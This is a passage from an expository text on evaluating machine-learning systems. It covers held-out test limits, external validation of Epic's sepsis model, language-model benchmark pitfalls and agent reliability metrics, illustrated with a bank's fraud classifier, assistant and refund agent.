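All of these measures describe the population that the test cases came from. Recht and colleagues examined how much a slight change in that population matters. They used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers, and a smaller collection called CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period. They hired workers on the same platform as the original study to check the labels and closely followed the original instructions.

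Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Chance could not explain these drops, since accuracy measured on 10,000 images should be off by about a point at most.

One suspect was repeated use of the old test. Researchers had tuned their models against it for years, so the models might have fitted its particular images. In that case, gains on the old test should have translated into smaller gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues found a close linear relation with the opposite pattern:

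$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%.$$

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and the models kept nearly the same ranking. This is good evidence against the worst kind of overfitting, though Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have lowered all the models' new scores by a similar amount.

Recht and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. Several workers had judged whether each image belonged to its class, and the researchers used the share who accepted it to build three alternative tests. When the average share was 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%. Accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points with the acceptance share, although all three tests contained correctly labelled photographs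 from the same pool.

For the bank, the result suggests that a held-out test is more dependable for choosing between two quite different classifiers than for predicting how many errors the chosen one will make. That is reassuring for a research competition, but a bank that has set limits on missed fraud needs to know how much fraud the classifier will miss. The bank's next month of payments will also probably differ from its test data more than Recht's new photographs differed from the old ones.

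### The sepsis model

In 2018, Epic, a US maker of electronic health record software, released a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), Epic's own studies at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

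*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, giving a recall of 33% and a precision of about 12%. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

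Part of the gap between the two results came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and was not wrong. A bill shows that a patient had sepsis at some point, so it is of limited use for judging whether a warning came early enough. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection.

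A model's measured recall can depend heavily on when an alert must occur to count. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters. The model raised an alert at some point in about 41% of encounters with sepsis, but recall within a six-hour window for sepsis was only 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

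The model's average performance across hospitals was also weak, not just its performance at Michigan. The 2026 meta-analysis pooled results covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Differences between sites accounted for nearly all of the variation in the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could therefore learn little about its own results from an average across other hospitals.

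Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare them, they chose the score threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

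| Site | AUROC | Threshold for 60% recall | Precision | Sepsis rate among included encounters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, and at three of the four its AUROC was within or above Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. But the hospitals could not have used one another's alert thresholds. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, therefore recommends reporting recall and precision at the alert threshold a hospital would use.

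These results may still overstate the model's performance somewhat. Following Epic's advice, the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count result by then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model was also sending alerts during the study. An alert could lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study counted as signs of sepsis, making the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

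### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same held-out score can behave differently when conditions change, even if they come from the same code and data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Which one it returns is more or less arbitrary. If only some of these models would work in the conditions of use, the held-out test cannot identify which.

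D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting values of the model's weights. Accuracy on the ordinary test was nearly the same for every copy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. It varied much more on heavily pixelated versions of the images, where it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

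Their medical example is closer to an ordinary deployment. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but quite different calibration on the new one.

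Models with similar test scores can also differ in fairness. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a language model 100 times to score how similar two sentences are. The copies' agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Each copy's tendency to link an occupation with women correlated with the real share of women in that occupation, but the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies. Copies that relied more on gender were hardly more accurate.

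Underspecification differs from the ticket-site shortcut described earlier. That shortcut lowered the error rate on the bank's data, so every well-trained copy would probably learn it. With underspecification, copies that avoid a shortcut score as well on the ordinary test as copies that use it. The bank could therefore train several copies and choose a better one without losing accuracy on that test, but it would need a different test to find it.

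This result is probably compatible with the ImageNet re-test, where the ranking of models barely changed, because Recht and colleagues compared models whose accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, while D'Amour's copies were almost tied. A large lead on a held-out test is usually evidence of better performance under new conditions, but a lead of a tenth of a point is very weak evidence. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to the particular trained model and should not be extended to its design or training method. If the bank retrains its classifier every month, it has to repeat the stress tests each time, even if the code is unchanged.

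### Tests that come closer to use

D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds of test that go beyond an ordinary held-out sample. The bank could use them as follows:

- In a stratified test, it measures precision and recall separately for groups of customers, merchants or countries.
- In a shifted test, it trains the classifier on payments up to September and tests it on October to December, or tests it on payments from a market it has just entered.
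- In a contrastive test, it changes one detail that should not matter, such as the format of a merchant's name, and checks whether the score moves.

Subgroup tests are important because a good average can hide a group that the model serves badly, but they need a lot of data. Suppose the bank's test contains 300 frauds, of which 15 involve customers over 80. Even if the classifier catches all 15, the true rate of missed fraud in that group could be as high as 18%. D'Amour and colleagues had the same problem with a model for skin conditions. For one skin type, with 798 images, accuracy varied between copies of the model by more than chance would explain. Another type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable answer. A bank that checks dozens of groups will also find some that look bad by chance, so it should test those again on new payments before changing the model.

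External validation, in which people other than the developer test the model at a new site, is good at exposing a bad model, as the Michigan study did with the first sepsis model. A favourable result is harder to use because the next site may differ. Local re-testing fits the bank's claim best because it uses the bank's own payments, definition of fraud and threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues still recommend local re-testing for hospitals, even though the sepsis model has improved.

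The best time for a local test is before the model affects anything. The bank can run a new classifier silently beside the old one and compare both sets of scores with later fraud reports. It still won't know whether the payments the old classifier blocked were fraudulent, so it could let a random 1% of those through. In the million payments above, that would give it 40 outcomes it would otherwise never see, but about eight of them would be frauds. A bank might reasonably decide to do this only for small purchases, though it would then know less about large ones.

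Local tests also go out of date, so the bank needs to monitor for drift once the classifier is in use. A random sample of past payments cannot show how well the classifier will do against a thief who searches for payments it scores wrongly. Certified robustness can guarantee that some small changes to an input will not change the classifier's output, but a thief who can pick a different merchant, amount and time of day can make larger changes.

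## Benchmarks of language models

The bank has no archive of answers with known outcomes to test its assistant on. When it chooses a language model, the first evidence it sees is usually a list of benchmark scores on the vendor's website. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, is a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a score of 85% means the model answered 85% of them correctly.

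Such a score looks like the result of a held-out test. But a held-out test works because the cases are independent draws from those the system will meet, the model has not seen them before, and each has a known right answer. A benchmark can fail to meet any of these conditions, depending on what happens between the question set and the published score:

| Step | What the tester decides | What can go wrong |
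|---|---|---|
| Item selection | Which questions to ask | The questions represent no defined population of uses, or were in the training data |
| Prompt format | Instructions, examples, layout | Another wording gives another score |
| Sampling | Randomness, reasoning time, number of attempts | The same question gets different answers |
| Answer extraction | How to find the final answer in the text | A right answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong |
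| Grading | Exact match, a person or another model | Many forms of the answer are right, and the grader makes mistakes |
| Averaging | Which average and error bar to report | Related questions count as independent evidence |

### Which questions, and what they measure

The bank can draw test cases for its fraud classifier from its own payments. Nobody has a similar record of everything people might ask a language model, so benchmark developers have to choose which questions to include. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language model benchmark, identified in a search of 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

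These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. The general finding probably still holds, though, because the shares are so low.

A benchmark built from convenient questions can subtly mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

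The choice of questions also determines whether a test measures the ability or property it is said to measure, which is called construct validity. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai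 and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A bank that relied on it to check for unequal treatment of customers might mainly be measuring how well the model reasons.

This could mean that BBQ is a bad test of bias, that the other bias tests are poor, or that bias is several different things and a model can have one without the others. The bank can't tell which from the score.

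### Questions the model has already seen

The bank can keep test payments out of its fraud classifier's training data, but it cannot do the same for a language model that a vendor trained on much of the web. Contamination occurs when the training data contain a benchmark's questions or their answers. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is a likely example of contamination. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, and conclude that contamination has probably raised scores over time. The drop alone would not show that contamination was the cause, because the new problems may be harder, as the new photographs probably were in Recht and colleagues' ImageNet re-test. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to show that the new problems are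 no harder for people, or for models trained before GSM8K came out.

Contamination can occur without cheating or an exact copy of a test question, because a model can memorise part of an answer or a closely related problem. Developers also keep the training methods that raise scores on well-known benchmarks, so over time their methods can come to suit those benchmarks in particular.

The most direct protection is to keep the questions private. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, and someone has to be trusted with them. A tester who sends the questions to a vendor's model also has to trust the vendor not to keep them for training.

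### Wording and randomness

Testers add instructions, and sometimes solved examples, to the questions they give a model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings of the instructions for MMLU and found that average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. But Messing also cites two studies from 2024. In one, by Sclar and colleagues, formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. In the other, reordering the answer choices changed models' ranks on an MMLU leaderboard by up to eight places.

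These results differ partly because Messing's method requires every wording to keep the same task and answer format, which excludes the kind of change that Sclar and colleagues studied. The 76-point spread is also an extreme, and it comes from models at least two years old. For a current model and a well-formed multiple-choice question, a difference of a point or two is probably more typical. That is still enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

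The format of a prompt can change a model's benchmark score for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers for each speaker, and El Filali and Bedar warn that a model may fail dramatically if the tester leaves the markers out.

The answer also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which makes results more repeatable but can change the score, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. At normal temperature its expected score is the average, 67%. At temperature zero it gets every question right for which the probability is above 1/2, so it scores 75%. If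 the bank's assistant will run at normal temperature, the 75% overstates its expected score.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation, because the way a provider's computers group requests can cause small numerical differences that change the answer. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing benchmark results, notes that at ordinary temperatures a model's scores in two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

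Testers also decide how much computation the model may use. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark discussed below, allows up to a million tokens per problem and lets the model run Python code. A bank customer waiting for an answer about a lost card will get a model set to respond much more quickly. The number of attempts also affects the score. A model that is right 60% of the time on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of being right all five times. Some published scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. That is reasonable when a program can pick out the correct attempt, but the bank's customer sees only one answer.

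### Finding and grading the answer

A program usually has to find the final answer in a model's output, and it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. For example, a program that looks for "B" will reject "The second option is correct". Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study, for the three models that both studies tested. The average rank correlation was only 0.25 on the four benchmarks where the model writes freely and a program looks for an exact label, compared with 0.74 on the ten others. The difference is probably due to HELM's prompts, which contained solved examples that showed the model what format to use. The result is consistent with formatting errors, but three models are too few for a precise comparison.

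Exact matching is the most common way to grade, and Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed. It works for a sum or a multiple-choice question. But if a customer asks whether the bank charges for using a card abroad, a good answer might be one sentence or three, and it may have to mention an exception for premium accounts.

Testers increasingly use another language model, called a judge, to grade such answers. This is fast, but the choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else in the test. Messing examined AILuminate, a benchmark of whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Three judge models graded 141 answers that four chatbots had given to 36 prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety score, or 73% when including their disagreements about particular answers and prompt wordings. Most of the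 disagreement concerned the roughly 6% of answers that were borderline. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error but require nine times as many gradings.

More judges do not solve the problem of judges that are wrong in the same way. For that, the tester needs people to grade a sample of the answers as well. Suppose the bank's judge flags a share $q$ of the assistant's answers as false. If it catches a share $s$ of the answers that really are false and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good ones, the true share of false answers $p$ follows from

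$$q = sp + f(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

With $q = 5\%$, $s = 80\%$ and $f = 2\%$, the estimate is 3.8%. If $f$ is really 4%, the estimate falls to 1.3%. The bank therefore needs to know $f$ quite accurately. Having staff grade 200 good answers would not be enough, because if the judge wrongly flagged four of them, $f$ could be from about 0.5% to 5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Feng and colleagues on allowing for a judge's errors when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

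### Is one model better than another?

After grading, the tester averages the results. A score on $n$ questions is an estimate, and Miller recommends printing its standard error beside it. When each answer is simply right or wrong and the questions are independent, an average score of $\bar{s}$ has the standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}.$$

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

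In Miller's example, two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM, a real benchmark of 2,500 school mathematics questions. The formula gives standard errors of 0.86 and 0.83 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 2.7-point gap, from 0.4 to 5.0 points. The interval excludes zero, so Dreadnought appears to be better.

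But MGSM does not contain 2,500 independent questions. It contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail in German too, so the ten versions carry less information than ten separate problems. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}.$$

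Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$. The added term is positive when answers to questions in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. In the example, it raises the two standard errors to 1.6 and 1.5 points.

One more correction works in the opposite direction. Both models answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to lower both scores. The comparison should therefore use the difference on each question, which removes some of the noise they share. If the models' scores have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

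$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

With Miller's correlation of 0.37, the results are:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for Dreadnought's lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent questions | 1.2 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| Clustered | 2.2 | −1.6 to 7.0 |
| Clustered and paired | 1.7 | −0.7 to 6.1 |

The data are thus compatible with no difference between the models. The benchmark would need about 400 problems instead of 250 for the confidence interval around a gap of this size to exclude zero. The models are fictional, but the size of the correction is realistic. With real Anthropic models, Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM and by 3 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

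Even the corrected interval depends on Miller's assumption that the questions are random draws from a much larger, unseen set of similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* therefore separates accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. Using results from 22 models, it shows that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. The bank cares about a different population, its customers' questions, which no error bar on MGSM covers.

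Adding questions also does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge and prompt. Messing included these sources in two applications and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the published intervals should have been two to three times as wide.

### How long a score stays informative

Even a carefully made benchmark may need repair, as FrontierMath did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it from original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours to solve. Epoch publishes only twelve of the problems, which limits contamination. However, OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

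In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, the update affected 19 of 50 problems.

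The correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements. One would expect a similar ranking if a wrong answer key penalised every model able to solve the problem. Errors affect absolute scores more than rankings, especially near the top of the scale. If correct answers to all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Nobody would notice such a ceiling from the scores as long as the best models solve only a few of the problems.

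A benchmark also stops being informative once it is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too highly for it to separate them. El Filali and Bedar consider MMLU effectively solved by the leading models. They note that ImageNet drove progress for years, but that a new benchmark can now go from impossible to saturated within months. Desai and colleagues left four of their 56 benchmarks out of the main analysis because the best model scored barely higher than the middle one.

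El Filali and Bedar recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, to leave room for measuring progress. They consider a benchmark dead if the best model already scores 80% at launch. A bank choosing between two leading models would learn almost nothing from their scores on a saturated test, though the test might still distinguish between weaker models.

### What benchmarks are good for

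Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. They are cheap compared with expert grading. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips for their whole study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Anyone with the questions can also repeat the test on a new model and compare the results with old ones, which would be impossible if each buyer wrote its own questions.

Benchmarks can also rank models well despite containing errors. Models kept their order when FrontierMath was corrected, much as image classifiers did when ImageNet was rebuilt. A benchmark can also measure a narrow skill well. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics questions, and object mainly to treating it as a test of general logical reasoning.

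Benchmarks can also help catch faults after a change, whatever the score means. If a developer changes the training data and a model drops 20 points on MMLU, something has probably broken. El Filali and Bedar compare this with the tests that programmers rerun after every change to their software. The bank could rerun a benchmark whenever the vendor updates the assistant's model.

The bank could reasonably use public benchmark scores to cut 20 candidate models to three or four, because a model that does badly on reading tests is unlikely to do well with the bank's help pages. The scores are much weaker evidence for choosing among the last few, and they cannot show how often the chosen model will misstate a fee.

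### What the bank's assistant still needs

To estimate that, the bank has to test the whole assistant, including its prompt, settings and help pages, on questions like those customers ask. It can draw these at random from recent customer messages, after removing personal details. The questions are then a sample from a defined population, which public benchmarks lack. Recent messages won't include questions about a new product, so the bank will have to write some itself.

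The bank should not use the same questions to improve the prompt and to report the final result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. It adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. If the bank kept a quarter of 600 questions for the final test, it would have 150. Even if the assistant made no false statements on those, its true error rate could be as high as 2%. To support a limit of 1%, the bank would need at least 300 final questions with no errors.

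Adding new questions is usually better than repeating old ones. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and asking 100 questions four times each gives an average score with twice the variance of asking 400 different questions once. Repeating and rewording a smaller set of questions is still worthwhile, because it shows whether two customers with the same problem would get different answers. The bank must then treat each group of rewordings as a cluster.

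The bank also needs to check each answer against the terms in force on the day. An answer can be right by luck, or because the fee in the model's training data has not changed. The bank can test for this by changing the fee on a copy of the help page and asking again. If the assistant still gives the old fee, it is not relying on the page, and it will probably be wrong the next time the bank raises its charges. Some questions should have no answer in the help pages, so that the bank can see whether the assistant says so or makes one up.

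Trained staff should grade the final set, and two people should independently grade at least some of the answers. Where they disagree, the bank's definition of failure may be unclear. For example, one grader may accept an answer that omits a fee waiver while the other counts it as misleading. Once staff have settled such cases, the bank can compare a judge model's grades with theirs and use the judge to grade thousands more answers. Staff should check a fresh sample whenever the model being tested, the prompt or the judge changes.

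## Task trials of agents

The bank can test its refund agent on staged disputes. It copies its payment system, fills the copy with invented accounts and has a second language model play the customer. The agent works on each dispute until it pays, refuses or passes the case to an employee. A program then checks whether the accounts match the expected result. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks for an airline and a shop, works the same way. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent solves a τ-bench task only if the final state of the database matches the expected one.

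This makes agents easier to grade than the assistant, because a program can compare two account balances exactly. It is harder to work out what the score measures.

### What the score measures

The result of a trial belongs to a combination of parts, and changing any of them can change the score:

- the language model, which chooses the next action;
- the scaffold, which controls what the model sees at each step, whether it may retry a failed call and when it has to stop;
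- the tools, including their names, their descriptions and the format of what they return;
- the simulated customer, who may leave out a detail or accept a wrong refusal without arguing;
- the grader, which determines which endings count as success.

Huang's definition of a deployment includes its users. By that definition, the bank's trial tests a different deployment from the one its real customers will use, even if the model, prompt and tools are identical. The bank needs another reason to think the result applies to real customers, such as a comparison of simulated conversations with real ones.

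If two vendors publish scores from the same benchmark run with different scaffolds, the gap between their scores does not show which model is better.

### Errors over fifty steps

Suppose a dispute takes 50 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent can never recover from one, its chance of handling the whole dispute correctly is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

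or about 60%. To handle 95% of such disputes correctly, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

Real success rates are often higher than this calculation predicts. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step, which raises its success rate to 78%. Some wrong steps, such as an unnecessary lookup, do no harm. Errors may also cluster in the hard disputes. If the agent makes no errors in half of the disputes and gets 98% of steps right in the other half, it still averages 99% per step but handles 68% of disputes correctly.

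One error can also cause others. An agent that misreads the date of a charge may search the wrong month, find nothing and refuse a refund that the customer is due. The number of steps also varies. Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on harder tasks, which gives an agent more chances both to recover and to go wrong. The bank therefore cannot reliably calculate an agent's success rate from tests of single steps, and has to measure it on whole disputes of realistic length.

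### The same dispute eight times

An average success rate does not show whether the agent always fails on the same disputes. For that, the bank has to run each dispute several times. If $p_t$ is the agent's chance of success on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the probability that it succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

Consider two agents that both succeed 80% of the time on average:

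| | Chance of success on each dispute | Average | All 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | At least 1 of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 100% on 80 of 100 disputes, 0% on the other 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% on every dispute | 80% | 17% | almost 100% |

If the 20 disputes that agent A gets wrong have something in common, such as a foreign currency, the bank can send all such disputes to employees. It can't sort disputes this way for agent B, but it could run agent B three times on each dispute, hold back any payment until all three runs are complete, and follow the majority. This raises agent B's success rate to about 90% if the errors are independent, but it would not improve agent A's.

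Estimating pass^k takes at least $k$ runs of each task unless the bank is willing to extrapolate. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, the estimate for that task is the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With four successes in five runs, pass^2 comes to 6/10. Five runs are too few for a direct estimate of pass^8.

If each dispute comes up once, both agents get about 20 in 100 wrong, so a low pass^8 does not mean that more customers get a wrong decision. The difference in pass^8 matters when similar cases must get the same decision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a company risks its reputation, and possibly legal liability, if it approves one customer's refund and denies another's in the same circumstances.

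### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured repeatability and several other aspects of reliability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. They tested the models on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and running code, and on 26 of the 50 original airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them in 2025, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

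Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks under altered conditions. They reworded each instruction five ways, in the style of hurried users who make typos and drop words. They gave tool calls a 20% probability of failing, for example by timing out, and changed date formats and data field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

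From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same cost and time | Outcomes varied between runs; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Faults and formats cost most models little; rewording hurt some models much more than others |
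| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of runs with no broken rule; severity of violations | Recent leading models broke fewer rules; most violations were of low to moderate severity |

Discrimination is the probability that an agent is more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

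Outcome consistency can be written as

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} s_t(1 - s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded. Agent A above would score 1. Agent B would score 0.36 if the bank knew its true success rates, but about 0.49 on average with five runs per task, because a few tasks would come out all right or all wrong by chance. The metric also gives full marks to an agent that always fails. This may be part of the reason why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

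Accuracy rose steadily over releases spanning 24 months by the study's count, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The three companies' leading models scored similarly. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare, severe failures, so it does not reflect the progress in following rules.

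That progress is good news for the bank, whose agent has to follow a refund policy. But charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation on τ-bench. The trend is also based on judgments by GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it judged, and the researchers leave human validation to future work.

The improvement in calibration also has limited practical use. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did modestly better. For most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest no more than setting aside tasks at random. A bank that planned to send low-confidence disputes to employees would gain little from such ratings.

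Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one might have given different results. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model supported it, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks.

### Would more capable agents be reliable anyway?

Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether their failures are predictable, as agents A and B do. One objection is that better models will make this unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that solves every task, since it is perfectly consistent and can be certain of success every time, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

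How much they can differ depends on the average success rate. For an average of $a$, pass^8 must lie between $a^8$ and $a$:

| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

So agents must eventually become consistent as their success rates rise, but only at rates well above 95%. Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to stay below such rates because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That argument is convincing for research but weaker for the bank, whose disputes do not get harder each time models improve. An agent might one day handle nearly all of them, but a high score on one wording of each dispute would still not show how it copes with other wordings.

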